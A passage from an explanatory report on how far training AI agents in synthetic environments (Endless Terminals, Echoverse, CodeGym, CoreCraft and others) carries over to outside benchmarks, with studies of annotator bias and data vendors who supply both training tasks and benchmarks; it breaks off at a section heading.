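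In their other test of the judge, GPT-5.1 graded each attempt five times, and 95.5% of pairs of verdicts agreed. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it is less informative about bias, because a judge that always favored a certain style would also be consistent.

### Do learners rely on the marks?

A recognisable mark does no harm if the learner doesn't use it. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) provides evidence of this from a simpler task than an agent's. Aperstein and Apartsin had GPT-5 nano write 10,000 course reviews, each about one to three of 20 topics such as workload or exam fairness, and trained small models to detect each review's topics. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed topics and false alarms. On held-out reviews from the same source, the best model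 in the main comparison scored 0.276. Naming all 20 topics every time would score 0.183.

Aperstein and Apartsin also ran a check with a generator held out of training, and concluded that the models had not simply learned one generator's quirks. Results on reviews by real students support this conclusion. On the nine topics that could be matched between the two sources, the best model scored 0.409 on synthetic reviews and 0.402 on 2,829 real ones. A language-model judge could nevertheless tell whole synthetic reviews from real ones with 93% accuracy.

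But the two test sets probably weren't equally difficult. A model trained on real reviews scored 0.767 on other real reviews, so a much higher score was possible on the real test. The synthetic reviews had unreliable labels, and a strict check found support in the text for only 77% of the topics that a review was supposed to discuss. This may have made the synthetic test harder, which could hide an origin gap.

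In the same experiments, one of the pipeline's regularities did affect performance on real reviews. The program that chose each review's content picked a positive, neutral or negative sentiment for each topic independently, whereas real students who like a course tend to like most things about it. Among reviews covering several topics, 50% to 72% of real ones had the same sentiment throughout, compared with 22% of synthetic ones. When Aperstein and Apartsin gave each synthetic review an overall mood first, models trained on the new reviews judged sentiment in real reviews more accurately. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the mean squared error fell by 0.23 on one collection and 0.16 on another.

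They also noticed that the program combined topics at random, while real students tend to mention certain topics together. Correcting this made no difference to the results on real reviews. Both regularities came from the sampling program rather than from GPT-5 nano, so a different writing model in the same pipeline would have received the same random combinations of topics and moods.

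## How far do gains carry beyond the pipeline that produced them?

Agent World Model tested its trained agents only on outside benchmarks. Other teams have tested their agents both on held-out tasks from their own pipeline and on tasks from elsewhere. The agents usually improved on both, but much less on the tasks from elsewhere. It is difficult to tell how much of this difference comes from shared origin, because the outside tasks were often also harder, longer or about other subjects.

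### Endless Terminals on three test sets

Gandhi and colleagues trained three models on their pipeline's terminal tasks. Two of them, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, were general-purpose models. The third, a version of Qwen3-8B from the OpenThinker project, had already learned to imitate 15,000 recordings of a stronger model working on shell commands and software bugs. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved before and after training. The last column divides each model's gain on the human-made Terminal-Bench 2.0 by its gain on the pipeline's held-out tasks.

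| Model | Own held-out tasks | OpenThinker tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Share of gain kept on Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 → 18.2 | 0.0 → 1.0 | 0.0 → 2.2 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 → 53.3 | 3.9 → 8.5 | 2.2 → 3.4 | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6 → 59.0 | 9.7 → 10.2 | 1.1 → 6.7 | 34% |

All nine scores went up, but Qwen2.5-7B gained 42.6 points on the pipeline's tasks and only 1.2 on Terminal-Bench. The second gain is about 97% smaller, so one might conclude that little of what the model learned was useful outside the pipeline.

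The share of its gain that a model keeps on an outside test depends too much on the choice of test to measure how general the model's learning was. On the OpenThinker tasks, Llama keeps 7% of its gain, Qwen2.5-7B keeps 11% and Qwen3-8B keeps 3%. Qwen2.5-7B therefore seems the least specialised of the three, although it seemed the most specialised on Terminal-Bench. Qwen3-8B seems more specialised than it did on Terminal-Bench.

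This is partly because the models solved so few of the outside tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.1 points. Qwen2.5-7B went from solving about two to about three, and Llama from none to about two. One more solved task would have raised Llama's share from 15% to 23%. With scores this close to zero, it also matters whether we measure gains in points or as ratios. Qwen3-8B's gain on Terminal-Bench was a third as large in points as its gain on the pipeline's tasks, but its success rate rose sixfold on Terminal-Bench and by a factor of 1.4 on the pipeline's tasks.

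Gandhi and colleagues attribute the small gains on the OpenThinker tasks to subject matter, since that set includes general software engineering as well as terminal work. The project behind the set was also responsible for Qwen3-8B's earlier training, so for that model the set is not fully different in origin. The model's relatively high starting score of 9.7% may already reflect this.

### How much harder is Terminal-Bench?

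A model that trained on neither Endless Terminals nor Terminal-Bench 2.0 can help us compare their difficulty. In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on both with the same agent program. It passed 58.1% of the Endless Terminals tasks and 38.2% of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, so a drop of about 20 points can occur without any training on Endless Terminals.

After training, Qwen3-8B solved 59.0% of the pipeline's held-out tasks, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2, but only 6.7% of Terminal-Bench. Overall difficulty can't alone explain the low Terminal-Bench score, because two models that did equally well on the held-out tasks should then do about equally well on Terminal-Bench.

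The difference between scores on the pipeline's tasks and on Terminal-Bench doesn't necessarily come from training. Before Qwen3-8B had trained on the pipeline, it solved 42.6% of the pipeline's tasks and 1.1% of Terminal-Bench, so most of the difference was already there. Small models may cope far better with short, self-contained tasks than with the long ones in Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek also had a more elaborate agent program and could keep much more of its earlier work in context. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, most of the difference did appear during training.

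The estimate of difficulty also depends on which model is tested. Ivison and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash passed 92% of 250 sampled Endless Terminals tasks, while Cheng and colleagues found that it passed 51.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. This drop of about 40 points is twice as large as DeepSeek's, although the two Gemini scores come from different agent programs.

Low pass rates can also be partly due to overly strict tests rather than hard tasks. Cheng and colleagues took 300 attempts that had failed the tests in their own pipeline and had four language models judge whether the agent had completed the task. By majority vote, the models judged that it had in about 68% of cases, though they may have been too lenient.

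### Turn limits, subjects and starting models

Gandhi and colleagues looked at the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks that Qwen3-8B failed in all five attempts. It got stuck repeating the same commands in 30 of them and ran out of turns in 20, including 11 where it did both. It had trained with at most 16 turns per attempt, while the test allowed 64, so it had little practice at recovering from a long series of mistakes. In successful attempts, about half of the commands after the first error were new, compared with 18% in the attempts that got stuck.

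In the remaining failures, the model stopped early with a wrong answer, often in a specialised field such as cryptanalysis or bioinformatics. It solved none of the 11 tasks in mathematics, machine learning and model training. The pipeline's largest categories are file operations and log management, so the model had little chance to learn these subjects. The developers might be able to fix this weakness by adding subjects to the prompts. The outside score could then rise a good deal, even though the remaining tasks would still have the same origin.

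A stronger starting model gained more from the same pipeline. Ivison and colleagues used Endless Terminals tasks to train Qwen3.5-9B with a newer method that allowed up to 64 tool calls per attempt and about four times as much text. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose 7.9 points, from 20.5% to 28.4%, which is more than six times Qwen2.5-7B's gain on version 2.0. The models and the training set-up therefore account for much of the weak transfer in the original experiment.

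Ivison and colleagues did the same with 12 other collections of training tasks. Of the 13 collections, 12 raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, although some of the gains were within the margin of error. TerminalTraj lowered it to 15.9%. The five best collections, including Endless Terminals, produced scores between 27.3% and 29.6%, with standard errors of about 1.5 to 1.8 points. One of the five, SWE-Smith, consists almost entirely of bug-fixing tasks. So training on tasks from one origin often helps on a benchmark from another, but the better collections' scores are so close that they are hard to tell apart.

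Gains don't always shrink with distance from the training tasks. After training on Ivison and colleagues' collection, the same model improved by 9.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but by 21.1 points on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, when it could use a terminal. Ivison and colleagues noticed that it had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems. Before training, it already solved 72.2% of the AIME problems, so it presumably knew most of the mathematics and mainly needed to learn how to use the tool. A much stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, gained only 0.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from the same tasks.

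### Synthetic websites and real ones

Web agents often train on imitation websites, because practising on real ones could mean sending real emails or paying for real hotel rooms. For *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built six such sites, including ones for email, calendars and media streaming. They recorded people using a real application, had a coding agent build a working copy, and corrected it over several rounds of human review. A language model with access to the site and its database then wrote the training and test tasks in separate phases, and the team removed any overlap between the two sets.

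On the held-out tasks, the new model, Fara1.5-9B, scored 71.8%. Fara-7B, an older model trained only on the open internet, scored 18.8%, and GPT-5.4, whose recorded attempts Fara1.5-9B learned to imitate, scored 79.4%. The six sites explain only part of the 53-point gap between the two Fara models. Fara1.5-9B is also larger, is built on a newer base model, and learned from better recordings on real websites. Synthetic sites made up only about an eighth of its training data. It also beat Fara-7B on two benchmarks of tasks on live websites, by 13.1 points on WebVoyager and 29.3 points on Online-Mind2Web, so a good part of the 53 points could be general improvement.

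Another experiment by Awadallah and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of synthetic sites. They built replicas of four live websites (Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub), trained a 9-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts inside the replicas, and tested it on the real sites. It solved 83.4% of the tasks, compared with 73.4% for a model without the replica training. The score rose on all four sites, by between 5.0 and 13.5 points, even though the live versions had advertisements, different layouts and changing content.

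The comparison model had trained on only a small amount of data from unrelated sites, so some of the ten points might have come from extra web practice of any kind. Training a model just as much on replicas of four other websites would show how much. The real sites are also not fully independent of the training environments, because the replicas copied their main features. The experiment shows that practising on a good copy can prepare an agent for the original, which is useful for developers who know where their agent will work, but it is weaker evidence about performance on websites that nobody has copied.

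*Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues), a later project by an overlapping team, reports scores on both its pipeline's own test tasks and live websites. The pipeline built ten imitation applications and two collections of pages for practising a single kind of control, such as a calendar for choosing dates. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 21,009 recordings of GPT-5.4 successfully completing tasks in these environments. The model's average score on the pipeline's own test tasks rose 30.6 points, from 36.5% to 67.1%. The gains on live websites were much smaller.

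| Benchmark and browser | Before training (%) | After training (%) | Gain as a share of 30.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, hosted browser | 66.5 | 71.5 | 16% |
| WebVoyager, ordinary browser | 50.9 | 55.6 | 15% |
| Online-Mind2Web, hosted browser | 40.5 | 43.4 | 9% |
| Online-Mind2Web, ordinary browser | 29.5 | 37.2 | 25% |

The hosted browser is a commercial service that gets around the blocks many sites put on automated visitors. It alone raised the starting model's WebVoyager score by 15.6 points, about three times as much as the training did. When a page doesn't load, the agent's score on that task doesn't reflect what it has learned. Scoring also differs, because the pipeline checks the application's database while the live benchmarks use a language model that looks at screenshots.

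Pandya and colleagues expected only modest gains because their applications mostly involve logging in and changing records, while the live benchmarks mostly involve finding information on public pages. They report that adding an imitation code-hosting site to a smaller training mix raised the score on the real GitHub from 58.5% to 63.4%, and they take this as evidence that coverage matters. These percentages would fit a test of 41 tasks, which would make the gain only two tasks. Their explanation is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it.

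### Shallow and deep copies of the same sites

Pandya and colleagues also compared shallow and deep imitation sites. A shallow site looks convincing but offers only short, separate tasks. In a deep site, an early choice changes what the agent can do later, so a task can involve a sequence of dependent steps. The researchers built both kinds to cover the same subjects as two live websites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face, and trained one model on each kind with similar amounts of data.

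| Live website | Starting model (%) | Trained on shallow sites (%) | Trained on deep sites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Hugging Face | 48.0 | 48.0 | 65.0 |

Pandya and colleagues read this as evidence that shallow environments can be worse than no training. The evidence is weak, since each website had only a few dozen tasks and a five-point change on Allrecipes is about two tasks. The improvement on Hugging Face after deep training is more convincing. It is about six of 37 tasks, and the agent ran out of steps on 9 tasks, down from 15.

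The same team built both kinds of site for the same subjects, so a change of authors or topic can't explain the difference between them. If the difference holds up in larger tests, it would mean that environments from the same source can transfer well or badly, depending on what the agent has to do in them.

### New date pickers from the same pipeline

The two collections for practising controls provide a stricter test within the pipeline. One has 100 pages with six basic kinds of date picker, across ten themes. Its test pages use ten other kinds, such as scroll wheels and calendar heatmaps. The other collection covers filters, the panels shoppers use to narrow down a list of products. It has 20 kinds for training and holds out nine more complicated ones. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by models trained on date pickers, filters, or both.

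| Test | Starting model | Practised date pickers | Practised filters | Practised both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date pickers, familiar kinds | 60.0 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 83.5 |
| Date pickers, new kinds | 34.0 | 54.0 | 50.7 | 57.3 |
| Filters, familiar kinds | 76.0 | 78.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Filters, new kinds | 62.8 | 82.1 | 84.1 | 84.8 |

The model that practised both gained 23.5 points on familiar kinds of date picker and 23.3 on new ones, so almost all of the improvement carried over. The new kinds were still much harder for it, by about the same margin as before training. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on the new kinds (94.7%) than on the familiar ones (89.8%), so which tasks are harder again depends on the model.

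Most of the gain on new kinds of date pickers and filters didn't require practice with the same type of control. Practising only filters raised the score on new date pickers by 16.7 points, and practising only date pickers raised the score on new filters by 19.3. The model must have learned something common to both collections, which could be a general skill at working fiddly controls or familiarity with the way this pipeline lays out pages and words its requests. Some of the gain on new filters may also come from practice at entering dates, since one of those filters is an airline's booking search, which would normally ask for them. Practising date pickers helped much more with new filters than with familiar ones.

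At least some of what the model learned was useful outside the pipeline. The model that practised both controls improved from 29.5% to 34.3% on Online-Mind2Web. This improvement is about a fifth of its gain on the new date pickers and filters, but live tasks involve much more than operating a control, so one would expect a smaller gain even if the skill carried over perfectly.

### Comparing ways of training on the same two tests

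Scores on two test sets can differ because one set is harder. We can avoid much of this problem by keeping both sets fixed and varying the training. If one kind of training raises the score on the pipeline's own tasks but not on outside tasks, and another kind does raise the outside score, then the difficulty of the outside tasks is a much less likely explanation for the first result.

Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*. Their pipeline turns programming problems into puzzles that an agent must solve by calling tools. In one example, the agent has to find the number closest to 8 in a sorted list it can't see. One tool gives the length of the list, another reveals a single number at a time, and a third submits the answer. A language model writes the tools, and the pipeline keeps a puzzle only if a program that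 calls them can pass all the tests.

The team held back 500 of about 13,000 environments and trained three versions of Qwen2.5-32B. They trained one to imitate the tool calls of solution programs, another to imitate successful attempts by a stronger language model, and the third with reinforcement learning. The outside score is the average over six benchmarks, including customer-service tasks, household tasks in ALFWorld and written exam questions.

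| Training | Held-out CodeGym environments (%) | Outside benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 42.3 |
| Imitating solution programs | 65.6 | 41.3 |
| Imitating a stronger model | 75.0 | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.0 | 49.6 |

Imitating solution programs more than doubled the score on unseen environments from the pipeline but did not improve the score on outside benchmarks. A team that tested only on its own held-out set would have considered this a great success. The same model improved on the outside benchmarks when it trained in the other two ways, so they were not simply too hard to show improvement. The agent must therefore have learned something specific to CodeGym, or at least to puzzles of this type, from the solution programs. One possible reason is that a program is written with the right steps already in it, so its tool calls contain no examples of an agent working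 out what to do next.

For reinforcement learning, the outside gain of 7.3 points is about 14% of the gain inside the pipeline, but the choice of tasks and benchmarks affects both numbers. Du and colleagues kept only training tasks that Qwen2.5-32B solved at most once in four attempts, to make sure they were hard enough. The held-out environments apparently went through the same filter, so the model's starting score on them was low by design, which left unusually large room for improvement. The outside average includes two benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, which the team added mainly to check that the model had not got worse. On the four benchmarks that require an agent to act, the average gain was 9.4 points. It reached 14.0 points in ALFWorld, though on a sample of just 50 tasks.

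Pandya and colleagues also kept both tests fixed and varied the amount of training data from the same twelve environments. As the number of recordings grew from 6,400 to about 20,000, the average score on the pipeline's own tasks kept rising. The WebVoyager score barely changed (54.8% to 55.6%), and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, so that drop could be due to chance, but the score clearly didn't improve as it did on the pipeline's own tasks.

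They suggest that each environment teaches only a limited amount of transferable skill, and that further practice mostly improves skills specific to that environment. The model's size seems unlikely to have been the limit on live websites, because Fara1.5-9B, which has the same number of parameters and also started from Qwen3.5, reached 86.6% on WebVoyager after training that included many real websites. Echoverse's model reached 71.5% with the same type of hosted browser. When Pandya and colleagues added more environments instead of more recordings, scores kept rising on both WebVoyager and the pipeline's own tasks. Those new environments came from the same pipeline, so the limit in this case seems to have been the variety of the pipeline's output rather than the use of a single pipeline.

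### What predicts transfer?

Training in one environment can also make an agent worse in others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, which found surprisingly good transfer from Sokoban, trained Llama-3.1-8B on one of four environments at a time and tested it on all of them. The model had already learned from demonstrations in every environment except Sokoban, because without them it could do almost nothing in SciWorld's science laboratory.

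| Training environment | Average length of observations (characters) | Average steps per attempt | Change on new tasks, same environment (points) | Average change in the other three (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All 12 outside scores fell, by 2 to 8 points each. (Another table in the study gives a lower WebShop score for the ALFWorld agent, which would make that agent's average loss about 11 points.) The environments differ greatly, so the losses don't measure an origin gap. But they show that an agent can improve a lot on new tasks from one environment while getting worse in every other environment tested.

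Training on ALFWorld lowered the agent's SciWorld score by 8.0 points, more than training on Sokoban (5.0) or WebShop (4.2) did, even though ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects through written commands. The researchers concluded that neither realism nor similarity of the text was the main factor in transfer. They found that transfer more closely matched how much information the agent has to read at each step and how much planning the task needs.

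They measured reading by the length of the observations and planning by the number of steps per attempt, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum. With only four environments, many other properties could produce a similar ranking, and the researchers call the evidence indicative. They did rule out one alternative explanation, that agents lose more elsewhere when they learn more in training. After longer training, the Sokoban agent had gained 68.4 points on Sokoban, more than the ALFWorld agent had gained on ALFWorld, but it still ranked ahead of the ALFWorld agent in the other environments.

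To test the effect of reading directly, the researchers added irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue, to the observations in half of the training attempts. The added text raised the average score in the other environments by 4.4 points for the agent trained on WebShop, and by a little over one point for those trained on ALFWorld and Sokoban. This is better evidence than the ranking because the tasks, commands and rewards stayed the same. It also suggests that developers can improve transfer without finding new authors or building a new pipeline. But all three agents still scored lower in the other environments than they had before training, by an average of 0.3 points for WebShop, 2.5 for Sokoban and 5.5 for ALFWorld.

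The model's earlier training also made a difference. Without the demonstrations, training on Sokoban cut the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0%. With the demonstrations, which included WebShop, the score fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. But the demonstrations did not include Sokoban, and models trained on them lost more of their Sokoban ability when they were later trained on something else. The score on an outside benchmark therefore depends partly on whether the model had trained on something similar before entering the pipeline.

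Training in artificial environments often helps agents with tasks from other sources, but the gain is usually several times smaller than on held-out tasks from the same pipeline. It is still unknown how much of that difference is due to the tasks' origin. The CodeGym and Echoverse experiments come closest to an answer, because they show scores rising inside a pipeline without any improvement outside it. But in both cases the outside tasks also differed from the pipeline's in subject and format. To measure the origin gap itself, the teams would have needed to compare their held-out tasks with equally hard tasks of the same kind by other authors, and none did.

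## What happens when the same people write both sets?

In 2019, researchers compared how well a model did on test questions by people who had also written some of its training questions and by people who hadn't. They were concerned about this overlap because a few crowdworkers (people paid to do small jobs online) often wrote most of a language dataset, and a random split put each worker's questions in both the training and test sets.

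### What a model learns about the writers

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) ran three tests with BERT-base, a small language model of the time, using three datasets. OpenBookQA has 5,457 science questions by 84 writers, one of whom wrote 24% of them. CommonsenseQA has 11,096 questions about everyday knowledge by 132 writers. MNLI has 402,517 sentence pairs by 380 writers, and the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

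For the first test, they added a code to each example identifying its writer. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, although the CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance. A writer's identity doesn't help answer a science question, so the gain must come from the writer's habits. If one writer usually makes the right answer the longest, for example, a model can use the code to favor the longest answer on that writer's questions.

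A model's input doesn't normally include the author's name, so the second test was whether BERT could identify the five most productive writers from the text alone. It did well on CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91 per writer, and scored 0.80 for the most productive OpenBookQA writer. It scored below 0.5 on MNLI.

In the third test, Geva and colleagues removed some writers' examples from training and tested the model on those examples. They compared its accuracy with its accuracy on a random split of the same size. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, first for five groups of five minor writers each, then for each of the five most productive writers.

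| Dataset | Groups of minor writers: average (range) | Single productive writers: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −16.7 (−23.3 to −12.4) | −1.8 (−13.5 to +8.2) |
| CommonsenseQA | −1.1 (−9.5 to +6.5) | +1.4 (−3.8 to +7.7) |
| MNLI | −0.8 (−4.6 to +2.5) | +0.6 (−3.0 to +4.6) |

The 23-point drop was measured on only about 44 test questions, so its exact size is uncertain. But accuracy fell by at least 12 points for all five groups in OpenBookQA. In the other two datasets, accuracy rose about as often as it fell.

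A small average change doesn't prove that authorship is unimportant, because some people write easier questions than others. To separate these effects, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a productive writer's examples into training, and removed other examples to keep the training set the same size. If the writer's questions were simply hard, this should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers. So training on an author's work helped the model a great deal, even on CommonsenseQA, where new authors had caused no drop on average. Part of the rise might come from writers who repeated themselves, since training on a near-copy of a test question would also help. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, perhaps because the dataset is far larger and the work is divided more evenly among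 its writers.

The results of a later study show no penalty for new authors. For *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) collected 1,225 reading-comprehension questions from 73 writers. They write that they replicated the earlier result, but in their table accuracy averaged 87.5% both when they split the data by author at random and when they ignored authorship. The model trained on only about 330 to 415 of these questions, so it presumably got most of its ability from earlier training and had little chance to pick up anyone's habits.

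The choice of training authors made some difference. Malaviya and colleagues looked for signs that writers were taking shortcuts, such as spending little time on a question or copying phrases from the passage. Models trained on questions from writers who showed these signs averaged 85.1% on everyone else's questions.

### New writers with old instructions

The writers of a dataset usually work from the same instructions, so a split by author can't reveal habits that come from those instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for such habits in 14 datasets. Each dataset's instructions included a few sample questions, and on average 73% of those samples shared one simple pattern of words. The same pattern appeared in about 60% of the questions workers then wrote. In Quoref, a test of whether models can work out whom a text refers to, 36% of the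 samples asked for a name in much the same words, and so did nearly 60% of the finished questions.

To check whether these patterns are just the natural way to ask such questions, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write new questions for two of the datasets, with and without the sample questions. With the samples, 68% of questions about the length of events used "how long", compared with 38% without them. For Quoref, 32% of questions followed the "name" pattern with the samples and 8% without. The survey was small, but the students did reproduce the patterns in the samples they saw.

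To measure the effect on models, they divided each dataset into questions with and without the pattern. They trained some models on only the questions with the pattern and others on all the questions. The table gives average F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for two sizes of the T5 language model on the six datasets used for both sizes.

| Training questions | T5-base, pattern | T5-base, no pattern | T5-large, pattern | T5-large, no pattern |
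|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the pattern | 52.6 | 44.0 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| All | 53.2 | 48.0 | 54.8 | 53.4 |

Parmar and colleagues express the drop as a share of the score and include a seventh dataset for the smaller models. By that measure, the smaller models lost 24.5% on questions without the pattern after narrow training and 7.1% after full training. The larger models lost 8.3% and 2.6%, respectively.

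Questions without the pattern might also be harder, but results on the seventh dataset, DROP, show that difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Its pattern is "how many" followed by a word such as "yards" or "touchdowns". A model trained only on questions with this pattern scored 75.7 on other questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest, probably because it had only practised answering with numbers. The same type of model trained on all kinds of question scored 78.9 on the rest, slightly more than on the "how many" questions.

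Tasks from new writers who follow old instructions therefore don't have a new origin. If a company replaced all its agent-task writers but gave the new ones the same guidelines and sample tasks, the new tasks would probably share many features with the old ones. The larger T5 models' performance dropped less on questions without the pattern, so today's much larger models may depend less on wording. But instructions for agent tasks also determine features beyond wording, such as what information the agent receives and what counts as success.

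### CoreCraft, a shop staffed by experts

Experts now write many environments for agents. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the data company Surge AI that simulates the customer-support department of a fictional online computer-parts shop. The shop has more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products, and the agent has 23 tools for searching and changing them. In one kind of task, the agent checks whether the parts in a customer's order are compatible, recommends a replacement for any that aren't, and calculates the new price.

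Surge AI's domain experts designed the tasks, and its annotators filled the shop with data. Each task has an expert-written rubric, a list of statements that should be true of a good answer. During training, a language model judges the agent's final response against the rubric, and the reward is the share of statements the response satisfies. For the reported scores, a task counts as solved only if the response satisfies every statement.

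The researchers randomly divided the tasks into 1,000 for training and 150 held out for testing. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, in one pass through the training tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Its score on the held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. They also tested it on three benchmarks from other teams. One of them, Toolathlon, has 108 long tasks in 32 applications, such as grading coursework or managing servers.

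| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | 25.4 | 36.8 | 11.4 | 15% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 68.7 | 76.1 | 7.4 | 24% |
| Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 8% |
| BFCL, parallel calls | 91.0 | 95.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| BFCL, simple calls | 91.5 | 93.5 | 2.0 | 24% |

The model gained the most points on the tasks by the same authors, and its gains on outside tasks were 18% to 65% as large. That is a much better ratio than Qwen2.5-7B achieved after training on Endless Terminals. But the model could have gained at most 9 points on BFCL, because it already solved over 90% of those tasks. CoreCraft ranks fourth out of five by the share of the model's failures that training removed. The figures therefore don't clearly show that the benefit was specific to Surge AI's tasks.

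They don't rule out an origin gap either. The held-out tasks take place in the same shop as the training tasks, with the same stock, policies and tools. One of the shop's search tools returns at most ten results without indicating that there are more. An agent that learns to search again whenever it gets exactly ten results has learned a habit that is useful in any workplace. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) report in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, a later paper from the same company, that the shop's database also writes the brand "Vortex Labs" without a space, so a search for the normal spelling finds nothing. Remembering that spelling is useful only in this shop. Either lesson could raise the held-out score, and the score doesn't show how much of the 11.4 points comes from each kind of lesson.

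One outside test, the retail part of τ²-bench, also involves customer service for an online shop, so a gain there could come from practice with refunds and orders. The paper gives no scores for that benchmark's airline and telecom parts, which would have helped to separate shop knowledge from general skill. The gain on Toolathlon is better evidence of general skill because most of its tasks have little to do with customer support. The gain is only about seven tasks, but the number of tasks the model solved in all three runs also rose, from 10 to 19. The model took more turns per task after training (33.2, up from 27.9), so it may simply have become more persistent.

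Mehta and colleagues attribute these gains to the expert rubrics and to the diversity and realism of the tasks. That is plausible, but they did not train the model on a simpler or synthetic version of the shop for comparison, which they list as future work. The results are good evidence that training in one company's environment can help elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about why it helps.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* reports a similar pattern for written instructions. Surge AI's experts wrote 1,000 requests with 10 to 40 requirements each, such as planning a schedule under many restrictions. After training on about 900 of these requests, a 4-billion-parameter model met 73.4% of the requirements in the rest, up from 57.9%. It also improved substantially on two benchmarks that other people wrote, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on the conversation benchmark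 MultiChallenge. These gains aren't directly comparable to the first one, because the scores on both benchmarks count only requests that the model handled completely.

### Companies that supply both environments and benchmarks

Surge AI also uses CoreCraft as a benchmark. Mehta and colleagues write that the company developed it "for training and evaluating frontier models", and they list scores for 17 model configurations, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 30.8%. Before the training experiment appeared, *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) had used CoreCraft to study where leading models fail. The company also published a 75-request benchmark alongside its 1,000 training requests, and *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* states that both came from "the same expert pipeline". Surge AI's sales page, *New Frontier data and RL environments, off the shelf*, offers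 clients help with both benchmarks and training.

Mercor, another data company, also produces both training and evaluation tasks. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann et al., 2026) presents Mercor's benchmark of 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The tasks are set in 33 simulated projects containing emails, documents and spreadsheets, and 256 experts from Mercor's own marketplace contributed to them. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in a talk included in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that some leading AI companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor.

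Foody also described training the open model GLM 4.7 on 1,800 APEX-Agents tasks, which raised its score in corporate law from 4.7% to 26.6%. Foody didn't say whether the test tasks were separate from the training tasks, or whether they were set in the same projects, so the result could reflect anything from memorised answers to real legal skill. Foody also reported good generalisation to two other benchmarks, but gave no figures for them in the talk.

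One company may supply both sets for ordinary reasons, since the same experts can write tasks for either purpose and the same software runs them. Barber and Denain name Handshake and Turing as other data providers that sell training environments. They also found that vendors can sell an environment to several AI companies at once, and that exclusive rights cost about four to five times as much. Several competing models may therefore have trained on tasks from the same vendor.

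This could distort a vendor's leaderboard. If one model had trained on the vendor's environments and its competitors hadn't, the benchmark would be a same-origin held-out set only for that model. The ranking would then partly reflect which developers had bought the vendor's environments. Neither Surge AI nor Mercor states in these sources whether any model on its leaderboard had trained on its environments, so we don't know if this has happened. Foody said that some customers want to lead a particular leaderboard, which he didn't name, and that Mercor considers the value of that goal when it sets prices.

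A shared company name also doesn't mean that the same people wrote both sets. Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter, according to Foody, and the company assigns separate teams to important customers' custom orders. Those teams may not include any of the benchmark's authors. But Parmar and colleagues' results suggest that the two groups could still write similar tasks if they shared guidelines and examples. Neither company has published enough about its instructions to judge whether this happens.

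Shared authorship also occurs outside vendors. One research team wrote all of RLVE-Gym, and AI developers write some of the safety tests for their own models.

### Having new people rebuild the test

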